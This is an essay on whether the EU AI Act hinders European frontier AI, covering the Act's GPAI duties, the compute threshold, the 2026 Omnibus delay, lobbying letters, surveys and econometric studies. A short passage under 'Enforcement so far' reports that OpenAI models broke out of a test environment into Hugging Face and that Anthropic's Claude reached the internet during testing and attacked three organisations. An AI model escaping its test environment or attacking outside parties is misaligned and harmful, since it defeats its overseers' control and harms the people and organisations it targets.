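# Does the EU AI Act Hold Back European Frontier AI?

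## What the Act asks of AI developers, and how its timetable changed

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a short list of practices, sets requirements for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many tasks and which other firms can build into their products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on GPAI models through its AI Office.

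The Act is central to a debate about Europe's weak position in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of training them. Industry leaders say the Act keeps Europe from building and using such models. Civil society groups and some scholars answer that capital, computing power and a divided market matter far more. The Act imposes at least two burdens relevant to this question, which fall on different companies and start on different dates, though people on both sides tend to speak of them as one.

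### Rules for uses and rules for models

The Commission's April 2021 proposal classified AI by use and had no chapter on general-purpose AI models. A program that screens job applications, for example, counted as high-risk because of what employers do with it, whatever technique it used. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI during the negotiations. The member states proposed a version in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, and the European Parliament wrote its own in June 2023. Negotiators agreed on the present scheme in December 2023.

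The older part of the law covers high-risk systems, which are AI systems used in listed areas such as hiring or credit (the Act's Annex III) and AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices (Annex I). Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. According to a Commission text on the Council of the EU's website, the main duties are data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The provider must also show that the system complies with the Act before selling it. A bank or employer that uses the system in its own work is a deployer and has lighter duties.

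The newer part covers GPAI models, whatever anyone later does with them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of such a model must

- keep technical documentation on the model's design, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
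- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who have reserved their rights;
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

Providers of free and open-source models can escape the two documentation duties, but not the copyright policy or the public summary.

Providers of "GPAI models with systemic risk", the top tier, have additional obligations, and the open-source exemption does not apply to them. They must evaluate their models (including by attacking them to find weaknesses), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on against theft and misuse. They must also notify the Commission, but they do not need its permission to train or release a model.

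The high-risk rules also affect frontier labs indirectly. Under the Act as amended in 2026, a company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. This applies, for example, to a lab that sells its model to makers of hiring software.

### The 10^25 threshold

The Act first uses the computing power spent on training to decide which models belong to the top tier. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations of a computer. The Commission can also designate a model below that line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Its guidelines set a rough threshold of 10^23 operations, a hundredth as much, for a model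 that generates language or images to count as general-purpose at all.

A provider whose model meets the threshold, or who learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue in the notification that its model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepts this argument, the extra duties stop applying from then on, but if it refuses, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

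The threshold dates from 2023, and training runs have grown since. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the European Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. The Commission can raise it through a delegated act, without new legislation.

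European labs have a stake in where the threshold for the Act's top tier is set. A legal-news summary by LexisNexis (2025) relayed an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that Large 2, a model from the French lab Mistral, had already crossed it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the load on local firms. Their lobbying is decent evidence that both governments thought the top tier burdened their own companies, but it doesn't show how large the burden is.

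### Who has to comply

The Act's opening articles, reproduced as they now stand in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cover anyone who places a GPAI model on the EU market, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge for it. OpenAI therefore has the same duties as Mistral for a model it sells in Germany. It must also appoint a representative in the EU, a requirement for all providers from outside the EU.

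So the Act gives American labs no legal advantage over European ones inside Europe. But an American or Chinese lab can release a model at home first and bring it to Europe later, or never, while a European lab that wants to release outside Europe first has to hold the model back from its home market.

Most firms that adapt someone else's model stay outside the GPAI rules. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that fine-tunes a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the company would have to use more than 10^25, which is a frontier-scale training run by the Act's measure. Even then, it would have to document only its changes. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

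The Act exempts models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The top-tier duties complicate the plain reading that a lab can train and test as it likes until release. A provider has to notify the Commission while the model is still in development, and the risks it must assess include those that arise from development itself. Two incidents in the summer of 2026, discussed below, have raised the question of where the research exemption ends.

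### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out the duties of model providers in general terms. Providers can find more detail in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document written by independent experts and published by the Commission on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters: transparency and copyright, which apply to all GPAI providers, and safety and security, which applies only to the few with models in the top tier. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply, while those that don't must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

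Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Mistral's signature shows that Europe's best-known model developer was willing to accept the duties, at least on paper, though it doesn't prove that they are cheap to comply with.

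The Code came out 23 days before the duties it explains took effect, which gives some support to complaints about legal uncertainty. For the first year, however, the Commission could not fine anyone under the model rules, and it treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

### Fines

That changed on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine for a GPAI provider as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher for any company with turnover below €500 million, so a lab with €100 million in turnover faces a maximum of 15%, five times the rate for companies above that threshold. Elsewhere the Act limits smaller companies' fines to the lower of a percentage and a fixed sum, but Article 101 has no such clause. It does require the Commission to keep any fine proportionate,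 and the expected fine is well below the maximum. Still, an investor in a young European lab could reasonably take the maximum into account.

The European Commission can also demand information, ask for access to a model, require measures against a risk, and have a model restricted or taken off the market. It says its first choice is to hold technical "compliance dialogues" with providers, and to use its formal powers if talks are not enough.

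### What the EU postponed

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts were due to apply in stages. As the date for the general-purpose AI (GPAI) rules approached, heads of large European companies asked in an open letter for a two-year "clock-stop", a postponement of duties that had been enacted but did not yet apply. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the request on 4 July 2025, saying there would be no stopping of the clock, no grace period and no pause.

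Four and a half months later, on 19 November 2025, the Commission itself proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June. The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
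|---|---|---|
| Duties on GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce them | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Same duties, for models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | unchanged |
| High-risk systems in listed areas (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The wording of the amending law confirms the first three rows. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrites points (a) and (c) of the paragraph that sets the Act's staggered dates, and adds a point (d). It leaves point (b), which sets the date for GPAI models, unchanged. The consolidated text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* therefore still applies the GPAI chapter from 2 August 2025, except for the article on fines, which applied a year later. The Omnibus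 changes only one paragraph of the GPAI chapter, on how the Commission assesses codes of practice.

The reasons for the delay also concern only high-risk systems. The technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were not ready on time. The regulation's preamble acknowledges "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". Critics of the Act can fairly quote that line if they make clear that it describes the high-risk rules.

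The EU has not paused or delayed the rules that bind developers of frontier models. The Omnibus eased a different set of duties, so it does not prove that the EU admitted to holding back frontier AI. It also left frontier developers' main obligations unchanged, so if European frontier labs do no better after 2026, that will not show the Act was harmless to them.

No GPAI duty applied before August 2025 and no fine was possible before August 2026, so any earlier effect of the model rules on European labs came through expectations. Expectations can matter a good deal, especially to investors, but their effects are harder to document than compliance costs.

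### Enforcement so far

The first known test of the new powers involves two American companies. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October.

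Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies.

The legal difficulty is the research exemption. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. By October, when Constantin (2026) covered the inquiries in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, lawyers had already disputed that the Act reaches that far. No European lab is under scrutiny here, but European labs have an interest in whether the Commission's powers extend to internal testing, because that determines whether the Act governs part of the work of building a frontier model or mostly its sale.

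### Four claims in one

The claim that the AI Act holds Europe back can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The Act does not require a permit to train a model. The boldest claim against it, that it stops European labs from training frontier models, therefore has to be about cost, delay or legal risk. The best evidence for that claim would be a lab that had the money and computing power to train such a model but held back because of the rules.

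A second version of the argument is that investors may avoid European labs because they expect the rules to be costly or unpredictable. This could be true even if compliance turned out to be cheap, and the effect would show up in labs' funding rather than in their accounts.

Another complaint is that foreign models reach Europe late. This concerns the use of frontier AI rather than its development, and a late American launch might even help a European rival. Privacy and competition law can also delay a launch, so a delay alone does not show that the AI Act is responsible.

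Finally, the Act may burden firms that build products on other companies' models. The high-risk rules, which the EU has just postponed, matter most for these firms. They could have a valid complaint, but it wouldn't explain much about why Europe trains few frontier models, except to the extent that these firms would have been customers for such models.

Each claim also leaves open whether the Act is the *binding constraint*, meaning the obstacle whose removal would change the outcome while the others stay in place. For example, a lab might need 100,000 chips for a frontier training run, be able to afford 5,000, and need ten more staff to comply with the Act. Repealing the Act would not let the lab train the model, but if it had the chips, it would hire the ten people and go ahead. Computing power is the binding constraint in this case, and the Act adds to the lab's costs. If an American company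 has a finished model and is keeping it out of Europe only until its lawyers clear it under the Act, the Act is the binding constraint on when Europeans get the model.

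## What companies and the Act's defenders say

People who run European AI labs are in the best position to know whether the Act has stopped them from training a model. But they gain from lighter rules whether or not the Act has hurt them much, so their public statements may be self-interested. They are more convincing when they name a particular cost or decision, and when they have acted on what they say.

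### The Stop the Clock letter

On 3 July 2025, a group of chief executives and heads of trade associations published an open letter asking Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three other commissioners for a two-year "clock-stop", which the Commission rejected a day later. The letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of companies led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst.

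The signatories wanted the pause to cover both high-risk systems and GPAI models. They cited "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations", a complaint about much more than the AI Act. They also pointed out that the Code of Practice was still missing, even though the duties on GPAI models would start within a month. They believed this endangered both "the development of European champions" and the use of AI across industry. They wanted companies to use the pause to prepare and the EU to use it to simplify the rules.

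The complaint about timing was fair, but the letter contains no cost figures and no example of a model that a company cancelled, delayed or trained elsewhere because of the Act.

The initiative's website now lists 58 signatories. Press counts at the time were lower, with Firstpost's *European firms in panic over EU's AI Act* reporting 44, so some people presumably signed later. Tech Defused's *EU CEOs want to stall the AI Act* included Alphabet and Meta among the companies behind the letter, but neither is on the list. The mistake matters because the letter is persuasive largely as an appeal by European companies.

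Few of these companies train large models. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, do, and ElevenLabs builds models that generate speech. Most of the others, such as Lufthansa, Carrefour, Mercedes-Benz, the sugar producer Südzucker and the puzzle maker Ravensburger, use AI or build it into products, so the high-risk rules affect them more directly than the GPAI rules do. They may reasonably worry that models will reach them late or cost more, but they have no experience documenting or testing a frontier model.

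### The founders and the seven chief executives

A group of start-up founders and investors had made a similar appeal three days earlier. According to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025), Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, drafted the letter after Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a freeze. Close to 30 people backed it, including a co-founder of the software company Lovable and the chief operating officer of the AI video company Synthesia. They asked for a pause until the law was clearer, and they too cited the Code's delay, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025). DIGIT reported that the mapping company TomTom backed both appeals.

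Julia Elf, who runs a new company with Schildt, told Sifted that start-ups might leave and that investors might avoid European companies "because of the extra risk". Several venture capitalists signed the letter, which makes it better evidence about investors than a founder's guess. But none of the signatories in Sifted's report mentions a deal that fell through.

Alexandru Voica of Synthesia raised the concern that each member state would interpret and enforce the rules in its own way. This is a fair worry about the high-risk rules, which national authorities will mostly supervise. It applies much less to the rules for GPAI models, which the Commission enforces itself.

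By May 2026 the complaint had broadened. The chief executives of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens published a joint article in several European newspapers, which Reuters covered under the headline *Top European tech CEOs call for easier AI rules* (Sterling). The full text, Ericsson's *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*, attacks "stifling, unnecessarily complex and often overlapping rules" but never names the AI Act, and it also blames fragmented markets and subsidised foreign rivals. The executives asked for simpler digital rules, easier mergers, more private capital and public support for flagship projects.

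Three of the seven, including Mistral's Arthur Mensch, had signed the Stop the Clock letter. If Mensch thought the Act was Mistral's main obstacle, he had a good opportunity to say so in this text. But seven companies had to agree on it, and only one of them is a frontier lab, so Mensch's own priorities might differ.

The seven companies have since made their alliance permanent. According to The Next Web's *Europe's biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*, the "European Tech Creators" have direct access to von der Leyen. They met her in late April 2026, shortly before negotiators reached a provisional deal on the Digital Omnibus on 7 May. It is unclear how much they influenced the deal, since Germany had been pushing for lighter rules independently. In the same report, Mensch said the Commission's plans to support cloud computing and AI were a step in the right direction but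 too slow, and that in two years "it might already be too late".

### Meta's refusal

The most direct claim about frontier AI came from Meta, an American company. On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced that Meta would not sign the Code of Practice. Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that Kaplan said this was because the Code created legal uncertainty for model developers and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He said this over-reach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and hurt European companies that build on them.

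Kaplan did not say which measures he meant. Meta also had an interest in opposing them, since it would have had to carry them out. Because it refused to sign, Meta can expect more inspections than the companies that signed.

In March 2026, Meta responded to a Commission consultation on digital rules with specific products and dates, which the open letters lack. Meta (2026) reported that its AI assistant reached the EU nearly 18 months late, in March 2025, and then only as a text chatbot, and that the chatbot on its Ray-Ban glasses was a year late. But the assistant arrived more than four months before any duty on GPAI models applied, and Meta attributes the delay to an "uncertain regulatory environment" without naming a law.

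Where Meta does name the cause of a delay, it usually cites a law other than the AI Act. Its plan to train AI on users' public posts stalled because of objections from the Irish data protection authority. Meta attributes Apple's late AI features to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and to the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large platforms. Meta's response therefore supports the complaint that AI products reach Europe late, but provides little evidence about the AI Act's part in this.

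The same document includes one company that acted on its complaint. The Dutch communications company Bird announced in February 2025 that it was moving operations abroad, and its chief executive, Robert Vis, blamed the AI Act and employment law. This deserves some weight because moving operations is a much bigger commitment than signing a letter. However, neither the GPAI duties nor the high-risk duties applied yet, and Bird's business is cloud communications, not frontier models.

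### Who signed the Code, and what that reveals

Twenty-one companies have signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission. Besides Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the large American labs, they include Black Forest Labs, Italy's Almawave, and France's LINAGORA and Pleias.

Mistral and Black Forest Labs signed both the letter asking for a pause and the Code they would have to follow if there were no pause. These positions are compatible. A company can think a law is badly timed and still comply once the EU refuses to delay it, and the Code supplied some of the guidance the letter had called for.

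A signature also doesn't show that the burden is light, since a company that refused to sign would still have to prove compliance some other way. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork, and the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, on how to apply the Code. Signing commits developers to much less if their models fall below the top tier.

xAI's decision to sign only the safety and security chapter is more informative. If the top-tier duties were the part of the Code that frontier labs most feared, one would expect a reluctant lab to do the opposite. Perhaps disclosure and copyright bothered xAI more. But this is one company, and it may have had other reasons.

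None of the letters and articles above reports that Mistral has kept a model out of the EU, or abandoned a training run, because of the Act.

### The case against a delay

On 9 July 2025, 43 organisations and nine individuals sent the Commission the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). They included Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC and the digital rights network EDRi.

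They argued mainly that the Act protects people's rights from certain uses of AI, and that a package meant to simplify paperwork should not undo safeguards that took years to negotiate. They also feared that even "targeted changes" would grow into larger ones, as they believed had happened when the EU set out to simplify its corporate sustainability rules.

They also answered the industry's argument about legal certainty. Reopening a law already in force creates uncertainty too, they said, and a company that has spent money preparing for a deadline gains little when the deadline moves.

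Finally, the organisations objected to deregulation "in the absence of credible evidence" that it was necessary or would work, and asked for a full impact assessment before any change. This is a strong reply to the Stop the Clock letter, which offered no such evidence, but it shows only that the companies had not proved their case. The organisations did not show that the Act was harmless to AI developers, and they gave no figures for their own claim that strong rights are Europe's "real competitive advantage".

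The letter's signatories wrote that industry was mainly responsible for the delay to the technical standards, and so should not use it as a reason to pause the Act. Their source for industry's influence over the standards is Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog that also signed the letter. The claim may well be right, but it concerns standards for high-risk systems and has little bearing on frontier models. The signatories also complained that industry had too much influence over the drafting of the Code of Practice, which Kaplan criticised nine days later for asking too much of industry.

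The signatories do not pay the costs of complying with the Act, and many of them are professional rights campaigners. They said little about frontier labs and did not argue that capital or computing power matters more than regulation, an argument made mainly by scholars.

The open letters may also make opinion look more divided than it is. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), which drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups, found broad support for the Act's aims but also concerns about how it would work in practice. The researchers chose participants for their range of views, so the study can't show how common each view is.

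### What the surveys found

Surveys reach firms that don't write to the Commission. The earliest of the three main ones is the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) by appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI. ACT | The App Association, a trade group for small technology firms, commissioned TechnoMetrica's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, pays the consultancy Strand Partners for a yearly survey, and Amazon's *AI adoption outpaces early mobile phone uptake* summarises the 2025 edition.

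| Survey | Who answered | When | Main finding on regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| appliedAI | 113 AI start-ups in six EU countries, plus 15 venture capital firms | Late 2022 | 51% of start-ups expected the Act to slow their AI development |
| TechnoMetrica | 557 technology firms with up to 250 employees, 123 of them in the UK | August–September 2025 | 59% of AI developers reported delays due to regulation |
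| Amazon | Businesses of all kinds across Europe | 2025 | 68% struggled to understand their duties under the Act |

The 2022 start-up survey asked about a draft of the Act. The survey's definition of general-purpose AI covered tools for tasks such as translation or image recognition, and 45% of the start-ups thought it applied to them. Far fewer would count as general-purpose AI providers under the final law. appliedAI distributed the questionnaire through national AI associations, so it probably attracted firms with strong views. One of those associations, the German AI Association, later signed the Stop the Clock letter.

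The survey's most alarming figure, the share of start-ups considering leaving the EU or giving up AI, is uncertain. It is 16% in the summary but about 12% in the body of the report. Firms could choose several answers, and 113 firms gave 142, so the two percentages may come from dividing the same 17 or 18 answers by different totals.

Half the start-ups that gave an estimate put the cost of compliance for a high-risk system at €160,000 to €330,000. appliedAI took this as support for the Commission's estimate. But the questionnaire had quoted that estimate just before asking, so many firms may have repeated it.

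Rachyl Jones's report on the App Association survey, *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (2025), compares the 59% of European developers who reported delays with the 44% of small American firms that did. The United States has no law like the AI Act, so a large share of such delays evidently occurs without one. The 15-percentage-point gap could come from any European rule, including data protection law. The GPAI duties were only about a month old at the time, and more than a fifth of the firms were in the UK, where the Act is not domestic law.

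Other answers fit poorly with the sponsor's message. TechnoMetrica found that 61% of firms expected regulation to speed up AI adoption by creating clarity and trust, and 59% thought additional rules would strengthen innovation. Asked about barriers, 47% of developers named development costs and computing power, while 38% named unclear or restrictive regulation. The association's president, Morgan Reed, nevertheless told Jones that Europe should "take a pause".

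The survey also found that 60% of firms got access to "AI tools" later than firms in other regions, though most of them called the delay minor. The App Association's press release, *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, describes this as delayed access to "frontier AI models", a much narrower claim that the published results do not support.

The AWS survey found that 68% of businesses struggle to understand their duties under the Act. That is a fair criticism of how the EU has explained the law. It is weaker as evidence of harm, because many ordinary businesses have few or no duties under the Act and have had little reason to find out what it requires. Steidler, in *EU Rebuffs Its Leading Companies; Pushes Ahead with Stringent AI Act*, nonetheless used the figure to argue that the Act would hurt many companies beyond the big American developers.

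Amazon adds that businesses unsure of the rules plan to invest 28% less in AI than those that understand them. Uncertainty may well put some of them off, but firms with big plans for AI are also more likely to have hired a lawyer to read the Act, which would produce the same gap. Amazon sells the cloud services that such firms would buy and is itself a GPAI provider.

Amazon's *Majority of European businesses now use AI* reports that 38% of start-ups would consider leaving Europe to grow. The 2026 edition covered 17,000 businesses. The figure is not specific to the Act, and Amazon also lists skills and funding among the obstacles businesses face.

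### Why small firms can't speak for frontier labs

The developers in the App Association's survey expected to spend a median of $46,070 on AI in 2025. According to TechnoMetrica, 69% of them built on OpenAI's models and 15% used custom or in-house ones. Almost none of these firms would train a frontier model under any law. They can describe building products in Europe, and their complaints may be justified, but surveying more of them would add nothing to what we know about frontier training.

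Only a handful of European companies could plausibly train a frontier model. To learn how the Act affects them, a researcher would need to ask what they had planned to train, what they changed, and why. Even that could miss some of the harm, since it would leave out labs that were never founded and pitches that investors never heard.

Two of the investors who responded to appliedAI in 2022 addressed the question more directly than most of the firms did. One reported having already moved a European start-up to the United States because of the risk of this kind of regulation, though the decision concerned a high-risk product. The other, from Germany, expected regulation to reduce investment, but also saw no trend among venture capitalists to back large models "unless government funding will be part of it".

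## Studies of innovation, start-ups and share prices

Founders and investors can be wrong about how a law will affect them, so researchers have looked for the Act's effect in records of companies founded, patents filed and shares bought. Four studies look for a change after the EU announced the Act, and their results conflict.

| What the researchers measured | What they compared | What they found |
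|---|---|---|
| New AI start-ups | EU and US, 2005–2023 | A fall in the EU relative to the US |
| Core AI patents | EU, US and the rest of the world, 2016–2021 | Faster growth in the EU than in the US |
| Share prices | Firms with each other, around April 2021 | Higher returns for firms with deep EU roots and fast AI hiring |
| AI medical devices | Before and after the announcement, over six years | No lasting significant change in most of the data |

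All four studies measure reactions to the announcement, when the draft had no chapter on GPAI models and any duty on them was years away. They are mainly relevant to the high-risk rules and to whether a law can deter people before it takes effect.

### New companies

The fall in start-ups is the critics' strongest statistical evidence. It comes from a master's thesis that used Crunchbase, a database of young companies, to follow more than 55,000 AI start-ups. The thesis used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. If start-up formation had fallen by 10% in the EU and risen by 5% in the United States, the estimated effect of the proposal would be a reduction of 15 percentage points. That estimate is correct only if start-up formation would have changed by the same percentage in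 both regions without the proposal.

The relative decline held up in several robustness checks, including comparisons with the rest of the world. But the data run to the end of 2023, so they include the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If the boom that followed produced more new companies in America than in Europe, Europe would show a relative decline even while founding as many companies as before.

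The same research found that the EU's data protection law (GDPR) had only a slight and temporary effect on start-up formation when it began to apply in 2018. The GDPR was then a binding law with large fines, while the AI Act was still a draft in 2021. It would be odd if the draft had done more damage, so some other cause is more likely.

The gap between the regions would understate the harm if the proposal also discouraged some American start-ups, since those that sell in Europe have to follow the Act too.

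Even if the whole decline is real, it covers AI start-ups of every kind. Someone planning to train a large language model had much less reason to worry about the April 2021 text than someone planning to sell hiring software.

### Patents

The patent figures look better for the Act. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) counted applications to the European Patent Office for "core AI", meaning neural networks, machine learning and knowledge systems. Applications from the EU were 97.9% higher in 2021 than their yearly average for 2016–2020, and those from the United States were 78.6% higher.

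They conclude that the Act did not suppress innovation and may have encouraged it in combination with public funding. The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. The only year it covers after the proposal is 2021, and the Commission published the text more than three months into that year. The baseline is centred on 2018, so most of the growth probably came before the proposal. Many of the inventions in the 2021 applications must also predate it.

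The result also depends on the choice of comparison. Patent applications from the rest of the world rose by 102.3%, slightly faster than those from the EU. The €43 billion Chips Act, one of the main public funding programmes that Tomić and Dragičević pair with the AI Act, can hardly explain patents from 2021, because the EU adopted it in September 2023.

They also stress that EU patenting never fell in absolute terms, but with AI patents roughly doubling everywhere, the proposal could have slowed growth in EU patenting without causing a fall. If EU applications would have risen by 120% without the proposal, a rise of 98% would be a real loss.

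To check whether low-value filings explained the result, the researchers repeated the count using only patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three. The EU kept its lead, with growth of 126.7% against 104.9%. But this is a doubtful measure of quality, because it counts a team spread across Munich, Vienna and Milan but not one spread across Boston, Austin and Seattle.

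Their more sophisticated test uses synthetic control, which compares the EU with a weighted mix of other countries chosen to closely match its past figures. For AI patents, the United States made up half of this "synthetic EU", and the United Kingdom, South Korea and Switzerland made up the rest. After the proposal, the real EU's core-AI share was 3.8 percentage points higher than the synthetic EU's.

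To see whether such a gap was unusual, the researchers ran the same exercise on each of the 11 other countries in their pool. The EU ranked seventh of the 12, a p-value of 0.583, so the result is indistinguishable from chance. The test could not have produced a conventionally significant result in either direction, because even first place of 12 would have given a p-value of 0.083, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that a single year of data rules out stronger claims.

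The researchers reran their analysis as if the Act had been proposed three years earlier and still found a shift in AI patents. They believe companies were responding to earlier signals, such as the EU's 2018 AI strategy. As evidence, they show that patents track a running count of EU policy documents on AI more closely than the Act itself. However, the count and the patents both rose during the same technological boom, and the EU may have written more about AI because companies were doing more AI work. The model's linear time trend would not fully remove the effect of an accelerating boom.

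The paper also addresses the fear that European talent is leaving for America. In 2022, inventors living in the United States contributed to about 98 AI patents owned by EU applicants, while EU residents contributed to about 77 owned by US applicants. Tomić and Dragičević take this as evidence against a brain drain. But patent records give an inventor's address at the time of the invention, so a French researcher who has moved to California counts as a US inventor, and the figures don't show how many Europeans have left.

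Patents are a poor guide to frontier AI. A lab can train a leading model without patenting anything, and AI patents can also cover small systems, such as a carmaker's neural network for detecting worn brakes.

### Research spending

Tomić and Dragičević also estimate that regulation explains only 1.7% of the gap between the EU and the United States in research and development (R&D) spending as a share of GDP, a figure that defenders of the Act may want to cite. The 95% confidence interval runs from −4.0% to 9.7%, so the estimate is compatible with no effect.

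The figure comes from a decomposition, which estimates how strongly national characteristics are associated with R&D spending and then uses the differences in those characteristics between the EU and the United States to divide up the gap. The data cover 33 countries from 2005 to 2023. Fragmented capital markets account for 51% of the gap, industry composition for 48%, public research spending for 34%, venture capital for 12% and market integration for 8%. With regulation, these shares add up to about 155%. The researchers attribute the excess to overlap between the factors, so the shares are not separate portions of the gap.

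"Regulation" here means the OECD's index of product-market regulation, a general measure of how far a country's rules restrict competition. The R&D figures cover the whole economy, including drug companies and carmakers. The estimate is some evidence that product-market rules are not the main reason Europe spends less on research, but it doesn't measure the effect of the AI Act, which became law only after the data end. Part of what the researchers count as fragmented capital markets also results from law, since company and insolvency rules differ between member states.

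In the paper's data, EU business R&D in digital services stayed between 15% and 18% of the American level from 2010 to 2022. The gap was already that large a decade before the Commission proposed the Act, so the Act can't have caused it but could make it harder to close.

### Share prices

An event study measures how much share prices move around the time of a news event, after accounting for the movement of the overall market. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, applies this method to the April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Firms with both a deeper EU presence and faster AI hiring earned higher returns when the news came out. Size, foreign exposure and lobbying did not explain the difference.

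The study compares firms with one another, and a share that falls by 1% has a higher return than one that falls by 3%. The result therefore doesn't show that the proposal made AI companies more valuable overall, or that investors expected the Act to be harmless or good for business.

The paper's explanation is that experience with EU rules is an asset, which it calls "jurisdictional capital". The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for firms that had complied with similar rules before. This pattern is better explained by an advantage for incumbents than by a light burden, because investors who thought the rules were trivial would have had little reason to reward experience most where the rules were strictest. Firms with EU experience also increased the EU share of their revenue when their rivals were less established there.

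An advantage for incumbents disadvantages new companies, including European ones, so the result could be consistent with the fall in start-ups. It isn't clear which frontier developers would benefit, since Google and Microsoft have far more experience of EU regulation than a young lab in Paris does. Share prices also can't show what investors thought of Mistral or Black Forest Labs, which are private and did not exist in April 2021.

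### Medical devices

Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, tracked regulatory approvals of AI-enabled medical devices, patent filings for AI healthcare products, and venture capital for AI healthcare companies over six years. They found no sustained, statistically significant change after the EU announced the Act. The exception was OECD data, in which averages differed between EU and non-EU countries, but this does not show that the Act caused the difference.

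This is modest evidence that the announcement did not cause a collapse in medical AI. A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed in six years of data. Medical device makers were also likely to react weakly at first, because they were used to strict safety law and the Act's rules for them were still years away.

Some press coverage has overstated the finding. *The AI Act, one year on*, an article by P.Sol. in the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*, cites the study to counter warnings that start-ups would move their research abroad, and concludes that the figures do not yet show the feared exodus. Graham and Nur Akcan looked only at healthcare and did not count companies leaving Europe.

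### What happened after the GDPR

The GDPR is the closest precedent with data from before and after it took effect. The EU enacted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 97,717 venture deals from 2014 to 2019, using difference-in-differences with American start-ups as the comparison.

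After May 2018, the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63% relative to deals in US start-ups, and the amount invested fell by 13.15%. Deals by European investors also fell, by 12.98% in number and 4.50% in value, but neither change was statistically significant. New companies and those that relied on data suffered most. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which published the paper, put the loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year in its summary, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), and added that the pullback eased over time.

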